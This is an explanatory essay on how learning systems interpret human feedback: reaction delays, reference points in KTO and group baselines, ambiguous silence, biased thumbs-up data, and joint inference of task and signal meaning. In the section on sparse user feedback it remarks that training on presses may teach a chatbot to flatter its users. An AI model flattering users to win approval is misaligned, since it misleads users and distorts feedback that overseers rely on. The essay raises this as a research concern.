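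People take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, and the researchers' wheeled robot chose a new action every 33 milliseconds, so each press came several actions late. COACH therefore applied the press to the robot's action from about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with less weight, to the actions before that.

The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, such as following a ball, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER it learned three of them and failed at the two that the trainer taught in stages, partly because TAMER kept losing earlier lessons. But the trainer was one of the paper's authors and knew which teaching strategies suited COACH.

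The advantage predicts whether people's feedback is positive or negative better than it predicts how large the feedback is. A dog that went the long way in all three rounds was behaving as usual, so its first step in the third round had an advantage of zero, yet people gave that step −18.3. In the second experiment by Ho and colleagues, praise for correct steps shrank as the dog improved but stayed positive after the dog had mastered the route. Teachers seem to judge a learner partly against its own past and partly against the task. They can follow its progress, since people's ratings of the dog's ability in the same experiment had an average correlation of 0.93 with its actual skill.

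Language models can learn from a reference point too. KTO, the 2024 method that learns from single answers marked good or bad, stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people see outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. For each marked answer, KTO calculates how much more probable training has made it:

r = log(probability under the current model / probability under the original model)

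The reference point z is an estimate of the average r for answers the current model would give. Training increases σ(β(r − z)) for good answers and σ(β(z − r)) for bad ones, where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and β sets its steepness. This pushes r above z for good answers and below z for bad ones. Once r is far enough on the correct side of z, the curve is nearly flat, so the answer has little further effect on training. Designers can also give good and bad marks different weights, which helps when one kind is rare.

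With COACH, the teacher makes the comparison before pressing. KTO treats the mark as simply good or bad, and the training algorithm makes its own comparison afterwards. If a user gave a thumbs up to mean "better than your last attempt", KTO would treat the answer as good.

KTO was still in use in 2026, and by then reference points were also common in training on automatic right-or-wrong marks. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a method that gives the model several attempts at each problem and subtracts the group's average mark from each attempt's mark. Before a final rescaling, a success counts as +0.875 if it is the only one in a group of eight, +0.125 if seven of the eight succeed, and zero if all eight do. This resembles a trainer giving less praise as the learner improves, but the algorithm calculates the reference point, so no person has to judge how good the model already is.

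### Presses about what comes next

Some presses are meant to guide what the learner does next. In *Reinforcement learning with human teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal let untrained people teach a simulated robot a new task by controlling its reward signal. People used the signal both to comment on past actions and to guide future ones, and they gave more positive feedback than negative.

Suppose the block robot has just mistakenly put a small blue cube in the box and is now reaching for a large red ball. The teacher presses to say "yes, that one". A learner that applies the press to its last completed action concludes that the teacher wants small blue cubes. Allowing for a longer reaction time would make this worse, because the press refers to an action the robot hasn't completed yet.

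Kindness also distorts feedback, making an encouraging teacher's criticism rarer and more reliable than their praise. Suppose right and wrong actions are equally common, and a teacher says yes to 90% of the right ones but also to 30% of the wrong ones, to keep the learner's spirits up, and says no to the rest. An action that gets a yes then has a 75% chance of being right, while one that gets a no has an 87.5% chance of being wrong.

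From a press alone, the learner can't tell whether the teacher means "good", "go on" or "cheer up". One remedy is a separate button for motivating the learner. Cederborg and colleagues report that teachers who had one were less inclined to use the evaluation button for encouragement, and the learner performed better. According to Griffith and colleagues, Thomaz and Breazeal also tried treating "no" as "undo", so that negative feedback made the learner go back to its previous state.

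### Silence from different teachers

A teacher's silence can mean that the action was right, that it was wrong, or nothing at all. Loftin and colleagues give a model for working out which is likely. The teacher first judges whether the action was right and gets this wrong with probability ε. The teacher then either responds or stays silent. If μ₊ is the probability of silence after an action the teacher judges right, and μ₋ is the probability of silence after one the teacher judges wrong, then

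P(silence | right) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Bayes' rule turns these into the probability that an action was right when the teacher didn't respond. The table shows this probability for teachers who never misjudge an action, assuming right and wrong actions are equally likely beforehand.

| Teacher's habit | Silence after a right action | Silence after a wrong action | Probability that silence means "right" |
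|---|---|---|---|
| Only objects, to 80% of errors | 100% | 20% | 0.83 |
| Only praises, 80% of successes | 20% | 100% | 0.17 |
| Responds to 80% of both | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |

Mistakes weaken the evidence. Loftin and colleagues estimated that their volunteers gave the wrong response 8.5% of the time, and at that rate the 0.83 falls to 0.78. The meaning of silence also depends on the learner's skill. If nine out of ten of its actions are right, silence from the teacher who only praises means "right" with probability 0.64, up from 0.17, because most unpraised actions are now right ones that the teacher didn't get round to praising.

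The researchers also counted how often people follow each habit, based on whether they responded to more than half of the right actions and more than half of the wrong ones. In two studies, volunteers mostly praised and seldom punished in 125 of 227 training sessions, and both praised and punished in 93. Many of these volunteers came from dog-training communities, where trainers often rely on rewards. In three other studies, paid online workers both praised and punished in 446 of 519 sessions, and mostly praised in 59. Replacing the dog on the screen with a robot, a snake or an arrow made no significant difference.

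Teachers who mostly objected accounted for only 10 of these 746 sessions, so treating silence as approval would have been a poor assumption for nearly everyone. Yet Cederborg and colleagues, whose volunteers were silent about 30% of the time, found that their Pac-Man learner scored higher when it treated silence as "good" than when it treated silence as "bad".

The result may reflect the videos more than the volunteers. The experimenters had played the recorded games themselves, so most moves were much better than random ones. Fake feedback that marked every move as good worked better than fake feedback that marked every move as bad. The learner therefore had a strong reason to think an unmarked move was good, even before considering what the teacher meant by silence.

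Telling teachers what silence should mean didn't reliably help either. When Cederborg and colleagues told half the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence as approval, those volunteers gave worse feedback. On the harder board, the learner's average fell from 413 points to 371, not far above the 354 it scored with no teacher. Telling the other half that silence would count as criticism made little difference, and the learner still did better with that group's feedback when it took silence as approval.

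A learner can also treat silence as a reward of zero, as one of the number-averaging algorithms in the rat experiment did, but silence then lowers the average of a praised action. If a trainer praises an action twice and then stays silent twice, the action's average falls from 1 to 0.5, and it keeps falling as long as the trainer is satisfied and says nothing. The algorithm that treated presses as verdicts avoided this by ignoring silence. A later version inferred each trainer's habits during training and learned the whole task in significantly fewer steps.

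Extra buttons can remove some of the ambiguity. In the Atari experiments, Xiao and colleagues gave the person a "cannot tell" option and a "skip" option for moving on after giving enough feedback. The learner didn't train on either, so uncertainty and a wish to save time didn't count as judgments of its play.

### When almost nobody presses

Users of chat products never agreed to teach the system, and most don't press at all. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) argue that those who do are mostly either delighted or, far more often, dissatisfied. In one deployed system they cite, only 34% of the feedback was positive, although an estimated 83% of the answers were satisfactory.

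Such a gap could arise if users are more likely to press a button after a bad answer than after a good one. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 830 are good. If 1% of the users with good answers press thumbs up, and 9.5% of those with bad answers press thumbs down, the company receives about 8 thumbs up and 16 thumbs down. Only a third of the feedback is positive, even though every user who pressed judged the answer correctly.

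In this example, the company learns very little about any one answer from silence, because nearly everyone stays silent whether the answer was good or bad. About 976 answers get no press, and 84% of those are good, compared with 83% of all answers. At Meta, where about one message in a thousand gets a heart, the absence of a heart is even less informative.

Morandi and Viswanathan try to correct the skew by sorting conversations into topics. They estimate the quality of answers on each topic, then weight each estimate by the topic's share of all conversations, including those without feedback. If users complain a lot about programming answers but most conversations are about cooking, programming no longer dominates the average.

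In its simplest form, the correction works only if, within each topic, users are equally likely to press after good and bad answers. This is a strong assumption, and it doesn't hold in the calculation above. The best version starts with rough knowledge of how often thumbs up arrive and how heavily thumbs down outnumber them. In a test with simulated users who pressed selectively, on a public dataset of answers scored by GPT-4, its estimates came within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true quality, while the plain average of the feedback was off by 25 to 43 points. Without that rough knowledge, every version tested was off by 22 to 33 points.

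The presses alone can't show how many answers were good, because different explanations predict the same counts. A company would expect 8 thumbs up and 16 thumbs down from 1,000 answers if 83% of the answers were good and dissatisfied users pressed 9.5 times as often as satisfied ones. It would expect the same counts if only 34% were good and both groups pressed 2.4% of the time. Training on the presses doesn't remove this uncertainty, and it may also teach the chatbot to flatter its users.

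### Yes or no, or a score out of ten?

A score from 0 to 10 has eleven possible values, so it could carry up to about 3.5 bits, while a yes or no carries at most one. But people may not use the scale consistently. To test this, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, asked 90 online workers to judge 100 short clips of a robot arm trying to press a button, then judge the same 100 again without being told they were repeats. Half the workers answered "good" or "bad" and the other half gave scores from 0 to 10.

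People gave the same yes-or-no answer to a repeated clip 76% of the time, but the same score only 25% of the time. Agreement on scores rose to 78% when scores within two points of each other counted as a match. The looser criterion doesn't fully explain that rise, because random scores would match within two points about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random yes-or-no answers. Scoring also took hardly any longer, at just under 30 minutes for the whole study compared with a little over 29.

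The yes-or-no figure gives a rough idea of the teacher's reliability, the C in Policy Shaping. If people's mistakes on the two viewings were independent, 76% agreement would mean each answer was right about 86% of the time. The true figure could be lower, since someone who makes the same mistake twice also agrees with themselves.

Scores varied more from person to person than yes-or-no answers did. A strict judge might give a 6 as praise, while a generous judge might give it as criticism. After correction for the number of comparisons, a typical worker's pattern of scores differed significantly from those of 84% of the other workers who gave scores. For yes-or-no answers, the figure was 58%.

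Yu and colleagues dealt with this by sorting each person's scores into a high group and a low group as they arrived. High scores counted as a yes and low scores as a no, with more weight for scores further from the other group. They then trained a separate TAMER learner on each worker's feedback and tested it on the robot, where the maximum was 14 points. Learners that used the sorted scores earned 4.2 points more on average than those that used yes-or-no answers, and 5.1 more than those that used the raw scores with 5 subtracted. The extra detail in the scores helped only after the researchers had worked out what each person meant by them.

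## Can a learner work out the task and the meaning of the signal at the same time?

A learner can often work out both the task and the meaning of the signal, because a wrong idea of what a press means usually makes the teacher look inconsistent. But if two combinations of task and meaning predict exactly the same presses, the learner can't tell them apart, however much feedback it gets.

TAMER, Policy Shaping and COACH each have one interpretation of the feedback built in. Cederborg and Oudeyer treat the interpretation as unknown, and their learner estimates it from the same data as the task.

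### One posterior for two unknowns

This formalism represents the teacher's wishes as a utility function, u\*, which scores each action in each situation by how much a fully informed teacher would want it. A second function, Ω (omega), gives the probability of each signal the teacher might send, given the situation, the learner's action, everything that has happened so far and u\*. A simple Ω is "press 80% of the time after a right action". Another is "press when the action is better than the average of the last six", which depends on earlier actions.

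Suppose the learner has a finite list of candidates for each. After the teacher sends a signal f, the posterior for the pair made up of utility function u and signalling process Ω is

P(u, Ω | f) = P(u) × P(Ω) × P(f | s, a, h, u, Ω) / Z

P(u) and P(Ω) are the priors for the task and the interpretation. Multiplying them assumes that what teachers want is independent of how they give feedback. The next factor is the likelihood of the signal given that task and interpretation, in situation s, after action a and history h. Z is the sum of the same product over all pairs of task and interpretation.

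The learner finds the probability of a task by adding up the posteriors of all the pairs that contain it, and finds the probability of an interpretation the same way. When the next signal arrives, the learner uses each pair's posterior in place of P(u) × P(Ω). If the learner considers only one Ω, this is the calculation Ruth made about the lamp.

### Two boxes and three boxes

Suppose a teacher wants a robot to open exactly one of two boxes, A or B. The robot doesn't know which box is right, or whether a button press means "right" or "wrong". The teacher presses the button when the robot opens A, but not when it opens B.

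Two explanations fit. Either A is right and a press means "right", or B is right and a press means "wrong". They predict the same signals for both boxes, so if each starts at 50%, it stays there no matter how often the robot repeats the trials.

The robot has still learned that the two questions are linked. If the teacher later points to A, the robot will know both the right box and the meaning of a press. But this only works if it stores a probability for each pair of box and meaning. If it kept separate probabilities for boxes and meanings, they would all still be 50%, as they were at the start, and the link would be lost.

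With a third box, C, and still only one right answer, there are six pairs:

| Right box | Meaning of a press | Signal for A | Signal for B | Signal for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | press | silence | silence |
| B | right | silence | press | silence |
| C | right | silence | silence | press |
| A | wrong | silence | press | press |
| B | wrong | press | silence | press |
| C | wrong | press | press | silence |

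No two rows are the same, so trying all three boxes always identifies both the right box and the meaning of a press. If the teacher presses only for A, then A is the right box and a press means "right", because a teacher who pressed for wrong boxes would have pressed twice.

This also works when the teacher makes mistakes. If each signal has a 10% chance of being wrong, a round in which the teacher presses only for A gives the correct pair a probability of 80%. A second round with the same result raises it to 98%. With two boxes, more rounds would not raise it above 50%.

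The ambiguity arises when reversing both the task and the meaning of the signal leaves the signals unchanged. For the block robot, "only red blocks, and a press means wanted" would produce the same presses as "only blue blocks, and a press means unwanted". Of the 27 simple rules, the six that require a single feature can be reversed this way. "Large red balls only" can't, because its opposite, everything except large red balls, isn't one of the 27 rules.

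If the robot allows for all 256 possible sets of blocks, then for every task there is an opposite task, picking up exactly the other blocks, that would produce the same presses if a press had the opposite meaning. When the robot knew what a press meant, a prior this broad only slowed learning. If the robot instead starts out considering both meanings equally likely, it can't learn which blocks to pick up from any number of presses.

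### Too many pairs to list

A computer can easily keep track of 27 rules and two meanings, but real teachers differ in many more ways. Cederborg and Oudeyer suggest modelling a teacher as having several ways of giving feedback, each with its own trigger. A teacher might press to reward a good throw of a basketball, press to cheer up a robot that looks sad after several misses, and give the maximum punishment when the ball goes through a window. If a press probably came from sympathy, the learner can ignore it. But each trigger adds unknown numbers, such as how many misses lead to a sympathetic press, and the sum over all pairs soon becomes impossible to calculate.

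Cederborg and Oudeyer therefore propose estimating the two unknowns in turn. The learner starts with a rough guess at the task and finds the interpretation that best explains the signals, assuming that guess is correct. Then it holds the interpretation fixed, improves its estimate of the task, and repeats. This follows expectation-maximisation, a statistical method from 1977. A robot exploring an unfamiliar building has a similar problem, since it needs a map to find its location and needs its location to draw the map.

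A learner that alternates between inferring the task and inferring what the signal means can reinterpret old feedback. Suppose a robot narrowly misses a basketball hoop and the teacher says "good robot". The robot might conclude that the teacher wants the ball to land near the hoop. If it later discovers that only balls through the hoop count, it can reinterpret the comment as praise for getting closer than before.

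The method can also hide an ambiguity. With two boxes, a robot that first assumes "a press means right" concludes that the answer is A, which then seems to confirm the assumption. If it first assumes "a press means wrong", it becomes just as sure of B. Cederborg and Oudeyer's version reduces this risk by keeping several hypotheses of each kind and dropping any that predict badly or become too similar to another.

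A learner can also choose actions that help it tell the interpretations apart. If it repeats a good action exactly, a teacher who rewards quality should press again, while one who rewards improvement should not. This would help the learner decide whether a press means that an action is good, as in Policy Shaping, or that it is an improvement, as in COACH. The learner shouldn't simply look for surprising responses, though, because random noise, such as television static, is always surprising but gives it nothing to learn.

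### Help from a signal the learner already understands

A single signal with a known meaning can settle the two-box problem. Suppose the teacher says "no" when the robot opens B, and says an unfamiliar word when it opens A. If the robot knows what "no" means, it can infer that A is right and that the new word is praise.

Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer (2011), in *Simultaneous Acquisition of Task and Feedback Models*, built a learner that works out the task and the meaning of the teacher's words at the same time. It understands only some of the words at first. As the teacher says things like "go left" and "good robot", it estimates a reward function for the task and uses that estimate to learn the remaining words. In simulations, it could learn the task even though the feedback was noisy and ambiguous.

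*Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) applies a similar idea to gestures that tell a robot what to do next. The robot isn't told that pointing left means "turn left", but it gets feedback on how well it is doing from a reward function, from a teacher who marks its actions right or wrong, or from both.

The robot stores a preference for each action in each situation, and a second set of preferences for each action given each gesture. Suppose the teacher points left at a junction, the robot turns left, and this goes better than expected. The robot raises its preference for turning left at that junction and, by the same amount, its preference for turning left when the teacher points left. If the teacher uses the same gesture at ten junctions, the robot's preferences for that gesture draw on experience from all ten, so they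 can guide it at an eleventh where it has little experience. When the two sets of preferences disagree, the robot follows the one with the larger gap in probability between its two most probable actions.

Earlier methods learned the meaning of gestures by comparing each one with the next, which required the teacher to give one at every step. Najar and colleagues remove this requirement by taking the size of each update from the robot's task learning, which continues whether or not the teacher gestures. The robot also remembers the most common gesture for each situation, so the teacher doesn't have to repeat it and an occasional wrong gesture doesn't replace the correct one.

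The researchers simulated teachers who signalled everywhere, only in some situations, or with errors, as robots learned to sort objects and find their way through a maze. They also tried the system on a real robot. The gestures sped up learning overall and reduced the number of signals a teacher had to give. But the simulated teachers had an advantage, because they could see which gesture the robot had stored for each situation and gestured only if that gesture was missing or wrong.

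In the maze, some squares also have two equally good moves. On one of these squares, the robot's own rewards may lead it north while the teacher gestures "east", so the robot can learn the wrong meaning for the gesture without making a mistake in the task.

### Looking for a consistent user

A learner may be able to start without understanding any of the signals. *The Open Vault Challenge* (Grizou, 2019) demonstrates this with a transparent safe that opens with a four-digit code. The screen shows some digits in yellow and the rest in grey, and the user presses a button for the colour of the digit they have in mind instead of typing it. In the harder version, the buttons are unmarked and only the user knows which colour each one stands for.

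Suppose there are two buttons, left and right, and the first digit of the code is 3. The user has privately decided that left means yellow.

| Digits in yellow | Button pressed | Digits still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | left | all ten |
| 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 | right | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 3, 5, 7, 8, 9 | left | 3, 6 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 6 | left | 3 |

The first press doesn't narrow down the digit, since "left" could mean either colour. The second press is on the other button, so the user's digit must have changed colour. That eliminates every digit that stayed the same colour.

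On the first three screens, 3 and 6 had opposite colours each time, so the three presses fit 3 if left means yellow and 6 if left means grey. The fourth screen shows both in yellow, so the next press will fit only one of them. The robot with two boxes cannot do this, because whenever one box is right the other is wrong.

When the meaning of the buttons is unknown, the safe needs one extra bit of information to find the first digit, because there are 20 combinations of digit and meaning instead of ten. It needs this extra bit only once, because finding the first digit also reveals what the buttons mean.

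Grizou uses the same method for signals that are never exactly alike, such as clicks anywhere on a screen or spoken words in any language. For each possible digit, the program labels every past signal with the colour it would stand for if that digit were correct, then checks how consistent the labels are. If the digit is correct, the signals labelled "yellow" should resemble each other and differ from those labelled "grey", whereas a wrong digit mixes both kinds of signal under each label.

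The method developed from work on robots and brain-computer interfaces, which let people control a device with their brain signals. These interfaces usually need a tedious calibration session, in which the user follows instructions so that the machine can learn what each recorded signal means. Grizou, Iturrate, Montesano and colleagues worked on removing this step, so that a person could start using a device while it was still learning their signals. The evidence from the robots has gaps. Najar and colleagues note that tests of one earlier robot covered mistakes in right-or-wrong feedback, but not missing or mistaken instructions.

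Grizou, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo (2025), in *Self-Calibrating BCIs*, extended the idea from a short list of digits to any face a person might have in mind. They recorded electrical brain activity from 29 people who watched two faces a second and silently counted how often one particular person appeared. An image generator had produced each face from a list of 512 numbers, so the researchers could calculate the distance between any two faces.

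Their program, CURSOR, takes a candidate face and calculates how far it is from each face the person saw. It trains a simple model to predict these distances from the brain responses, then trains another after shuffling the responses so that they no longer match the faces. The candidate's score is

S = prediction error with shuffled responses / prediction error with real responses

A high score means that the brain responses carry information about distance from that candidate. The correct face should score highest if a brain response depends on how far the face on the screen is from the one the person has in mind, the target. Faces that are equally far from the target will then produce similar responses. If those faces lie in all directions around the target, only the target is equally far from them all, so the responses predict distances from any other face less well. The program doesn't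 need to know whether a strong response means "near" or "far", because the model can learn either.

When CURSOR ranked 60 candidate faces, the correct one came about seventh on average, compared with about 30th by chance. When it searched for a face instead, it ended up an average of 0.93 units from the target. People in a separate test couldn't tell faces apart at distances up to 1.6 units.

These results don't yet show that CURSOR could work out a target face from one person's brain responses in a single session. Each person contributed only about 320 of the 9,234 responses, so the researchers pooled them. Because the participants had looked for different targets, the researchers also replaced the faces they had seen with new ones at the same distances from a single target for each test. This made the pairings of faces with real brain responses partly artificial. The researchers also haven't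 tested the program in real time.

### When guesses are usually wrong

The third box helped because most boxes were wrong. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a general method. Their learner sees a situation, chooses one of K actions and receives feedback in an unfamiliar form, such as a gesture or a sound. The feedback depends on a hidden reward, which is 1 if the action was right and 0 if it was wrong.

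The learner has to find both a policy and a decoder, a function that converts the feedback into an estimated reward between 0 and 1. If it only tried to maximise the estimated reward, it could cheat by decoding everything as 1. So it maximises the difference between the estimated reward of its policy and that of random guessing. If the feedback depends only on the hidden reward, this difference equals

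(V(policy) − V(random)) × (d₁ − d₀)

V is the true average reward. The decoder's average output is d₁ when the hidden reward is 1 and d₀ when it is 0.

The product is large for a good policy with a correct decoder. But it is also positive for a policy worse than random with a reversed decoder, because both factors are then negative. The learner can reject this mirror image only if random guessing is wrong more often than right. With ten actions, random guessing is right 10% of the time, so a perfect policy with a perfect decoder scores 0.9, while the reversed solution can't score more than 0.1. With three actions, the figures are 0.67 and 0.33. With two actions, both are 0.5, so the learner can't tell the two solutions apart, like the robot with two boxes.

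Xie and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. The learner classified an image of a digit, then received a picture of a 1 if it was right or a 0 if it was wrong. It was not told what the pictures meant. After 60,000 examples, it classified 82% of new digits correctly. A learner that received the reward directly reached 86%, and one that was given the correct digit each time reached 91%.

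Sorting the feedback pictures into two groups wouldn't work in general, though it would have been enough here. Xie and colleagues describe ten versions of the task. In each, the learner sees a picture of one particular digit after a correct answer, and any of the other nine with equal probability after a wrong one. Random guesses are right a tenth of the time, so they produce all ten digits equally often in every version. The learner can identify the digit that marks success only by finding a policy that makes it appear more often.

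The method relies on feedback depending only on the reward, but people's feedback often depends on other things too. If a screen shows someone a 7, their brain responds to the 7 as well as to whether it was the right answer. Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, therefore allow the feedback to depend on the action too. For each action separately, their learner looks for a way to read the feedback and a way to predict the reward from the situation, so that the two agree as closely as possible.

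Even so, the learner can't tell from the feedback whether the rewards for each action are reversed, because every environment has a counterpart with all the rewards reversed and identical feedback. Xie and colleagues resolve this by assuming that the learner knows, for each action, a policy under which that action is usually right or usually wrong. In a guessing game, for example, "7" chosen at random is usually wrong, so if the decoder marks more than half of those guesses as right, the learner reverses the decoder.

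They tested this with simulated brain scans of a person who thinks of a 7, 8 or 9 and then sees the machine's guess. After 666 trials, the new method guessed 89% of the numbers correctly with 1% noise in the feedback and 64% with 10% noise. The 2021 method stayed at about 33%, which is chance.

On 271 standard classification datasets, the new method averaged 36%, compared with 58% for a learner that saw the rewards. On the 83 datasets with at least 70,000 examples, the new method reached 50%, compared with 58% for the learner that saw the rewards. A learner that has to discover what the feedback means may therefore need far more of it, which is a serious drawback when a person has to provide it.

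Both methods also assume that the meaning of the feedback stays fixed. Unlike COACH, neither allows for a teacher whose standards rise as the learner improves.

### Where does the prior over interpretations come from?

Each of these learners replaces a fixed meaning for the signal with another assumption. The safe relies on each button always standing for the same colour, CURSOR relies on brain responses tracking a particular measure of distance, and the learners with hidden rewards rely on information about when guessing goes badly. In the formalism, these assumptions belong to P(Ω), the prior over interpretations, which a designer still has to choose.

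Cederborg and Oudeyer suggest that a learner could estimate this prior from experience with many teachers. Suppose a robot has solved three-box tasks with many people and found that 90% of them pressed for the right box. It then meets a new teacher and a task with only two boxes. If the teacher presses for A and stays silent for B, the robot can now be 90% sure that A is right, instead of 50%.

The robot learned how common each kind of teacher was from tasks in which it could tell what a press meant. If all the earlier tasks had involved two boxes, every teacher's presses would have fitted both meanings, and the robot would have learned nothing about this. Such experience also helps only if the new teacher resembles the old ones. In the studies by Loftin and colleagues, volunteers and paid online workers had such different habits that experience with one group would have been a poor guide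 to the other.

A designer could also treat this resemblance as uncertain, then the learner's method of estimating it, and so on without end. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (Demski, 2021) proposes accepting this regress and building a learner that can be corrected at every level. It would learn what people want, how to interpret their feedback, how to improve its interpretations, and so on. It would treat no feedback at any level as certain. People could say how sure they were of an answer, and the learner could later reinterpret old answers. Since people can give explicit feedback at only a few levels, the learner would have to apply lessons from one level to the others.

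Suppose the block robot has spent a month treating silence as "no", and the teacher then mentions having been out of the room half the time. If the robot kept a record of its actions and the teacher's signals, it could recalculate its conclusions with a better interpretation of silence. If it kept only the conclusions, it would have to start again. It could also learn a more general lesson, to be more cautious about silence from other people.

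But extra levels don't help with a single teacher and two boxes. Cederborg and Oudeyer point out that, for the learner, being unsure which prior is correct is the same as having a single prior, the average of the candidates weighted by their probabilities. If that average treats the two meanings of a press as equally likely, the robot stays at 50% no matter how many levels it has. Extra levels help only when they let the robot use other evidence, such as experience with other teachers or a comment about what the presses meant.

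Demski also wants people to be able to correct the way a learner thinks, not just its answers. Bayes' rule allows a person to rule out a bad hypothesis, but this doesn't teach the learner to avoid similar ones. A second set of hypotheses could learn to recognise the bad ones, but nobody would be checking the second set. Demski would rather have hypotheses that also judge one another, but says it is unclear how to update them. A new observation would change the probability of some hypotheses, and therefore how much the learner trusted their judgments of the others. That would change the probabilities of the others too, which Demski suspects would conflict with Bayes' rule.

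## What stays ambiguous however many answers arrive?

Even unlimited yes-or-no answers may not settle what to do in situations nobody has tried, which of several acceptable options is best, whether an odd press reflected the teacher's wishes or was a mistake, or what the teacher thought was happening. The robot with two boxes was stuck because it couldn't tell what a press meant, but these ambiguities can remain even when that meaning is clear.

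In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) describe such ambiguities in general terms. They model a data source as a function f that maps a reward function R to everything the learner would observe from unlimited data. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that data can separate R₁ from R₂. The reward function is then only *partially identifiable*, meaning that the data rule out some candidates but always leave several.

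Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the designer needs the reward function for. Let g(R) be what the designer wants from a reward function R, such as the best policy. The data are sufficient if any two reward functions with the same f also have the same g. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, so the difference doesn't matter for a robot that only has to act well.

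### Blocks nobody offered

Suppose the block robot has only encountered red blocks, and the teacher presses for every ball and never for a cube. "Red balls" and "balls of any colour" predict the same presses, so if the robot initially assigned "any colour" twice the probability of "red", that ratio will be unchanged after a million presses.

This does no harm as long as no blue ball appears. Skalse and colleagues show that rewards for steps the robot can never reach usually affect neither the data nor how well its policy performs. But if someone puts blue balls on the table, the robot's first choice depends entirely on its prior. A single trial with a blue ball would resolve the ambiguity, provided the teacher answers reliably.

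Smaller changes in the surroundings can cause the same trouble. Suppose a block pushed by the robot lands on a shelf half the time and on the floor the other half. The teacher judges the decision to push without waiting to see where the block lands, and the feedback shows that a push is worth 0 on average. The shelf could be worth +1 and the floor −1, or the other way round. If the robot then moves to a room where every push puts the block on the shelf, a push is worth either +1 or −1, and the old feedback doesn't show which.

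Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for data that depend only on how good each action is on average. If an action's possible results or their probabilities change in the new surroundings, the old data are compatible with any average reward for that action. Demonstrations are data of this kind, and so is feedback if it matches the advantage, as COACH assumes it does.

The ambiguity disappears if the teacher looks at where each block lands before pressing, because the shelf and the floor then get separate feedback. Feedback from a second room can also help. If pushes there reach the shelf 80% of the time and the teacher values them at 0.6 on average, only values of +1 for the shelf and −1 for the floor fit the feedback from both rooms.

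### Which acceptable option is best?

Suppose a cooking robot can make soup, pasta or toast, and the teacher says yes to any dish worth at least 5 points to them. If soup is worth 9, pasta 6 and toast 1, the answers are yes, yes and no. The answers are the same if soup is worth 6 and pasta 9. The robot learns to avoid toast, but it can't learn whether the teacher prefers soup or pasta, however often it cooks all three.

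A teacher who sometimes hesitates gives more away. Suppose the chance of a yes rises smoothly with the value u of the dish:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u − 5)))

Here β measures how decisive the teacher is. With β at 0.5, soup worth 9 gets a yes 88% of the time, pasta worth 6 gets one 62% of the time, and toast 12%. After 20 servings of each, soup will have more yeses than pasta in about 96% of cases. If β is very large, both dishes get a yes almost every time, so the data no longer show that soup is worth more.

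Errors that are equally likely for every dish don't reveal which dish the teacher likes more. If the teacher presses the wrong button 10% of the time regardless of the dish, soup and pasta both get a yes 90% of the time. Hesitation reveals the teacher's preference only if it depends on how much the teacher likes the dish. A teacher who hesitates over pasta because the kitchen is too dark to see it properly would mislead the robot.

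Asking "which is better?" reveals the order of the teacher's preferences, but even perfectly consistent answers don't reveal how strong those preferences are. Suppose the teacher always prefers soup to pasta and pasta to toast. The robot has a soup recipe that fails half the time and leaves the teacher with toast. If soup is worth 9 and toast is worth 1, trying the recipe is worth 5 on average. The robot should make pasta if pasta is worth 6, but should risk the soup if pasta is worth 2. The teacher's comparisons would be the same in both cases.

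If the teacher's choices between two dishes follow the same kind of smooth curve, how often the teacher picks each one shows how far apart they are in value. With β at 0.5, the teacher picks the better dish 82% of the time when it is worth 3 points more, and 62% of the time when it is worth 1 point more. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons with this kind of noise leave less ambiguity than noiseless comparisons, but they add that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

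The table gives some of their results about what unlimited data can't determine.

| What the learner observes | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Rewards for unreachable steps, and bonuses that cancel out over a run |
| Noiseless comparisons of any two stretches | Rewards for impossible steps, the overall scale and, in some environments, everything about the other rewards except their order and which are zero |
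| A perfect expert's complete policy | Any change to the rewards that leaves the same actions best |

A bonus cancels out if, for example, the robot gains a point for picking up a block and loses it again for putting the block down. The general form is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the action a takes the robot from situation s to situation s′. Φ gives each situation a number, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Over a complete run, all the added terms cancel except the one for the starting situation. If that one is the same for every start, every run's total shifts by the same amount, so comparisons between runs don't change and neither does the best policy.

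Even a teacher who never hesitates can reveal how they rank the dishes if the robot asks about risky plans. Suppose the robot proposes a recipe that works 60% of the time and otherwise produces toast, which is worth 1. The teacher judges the plan before the cooking starts and says yes if it is worth at least 5 on average. If soup is worth 9, trying to make it is worth 5.8 on average and gets a yes. If pasta is worth 6, trying to make it is worth 4.0 and gets a no. By varying the odds, the robot finds that the teacher accepts soup at a 50% chance of success but pasta only at 80%, so the teacher must prefer soup.

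In the main example of Laidlaw and Russell's *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Treating a patient who isn't having one incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat a patient who is incurs a loss of 1 − c. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is (1 − q)c from treating and q(1 − c) from not treating. The doctor should therefore treat whenever q is at least c.

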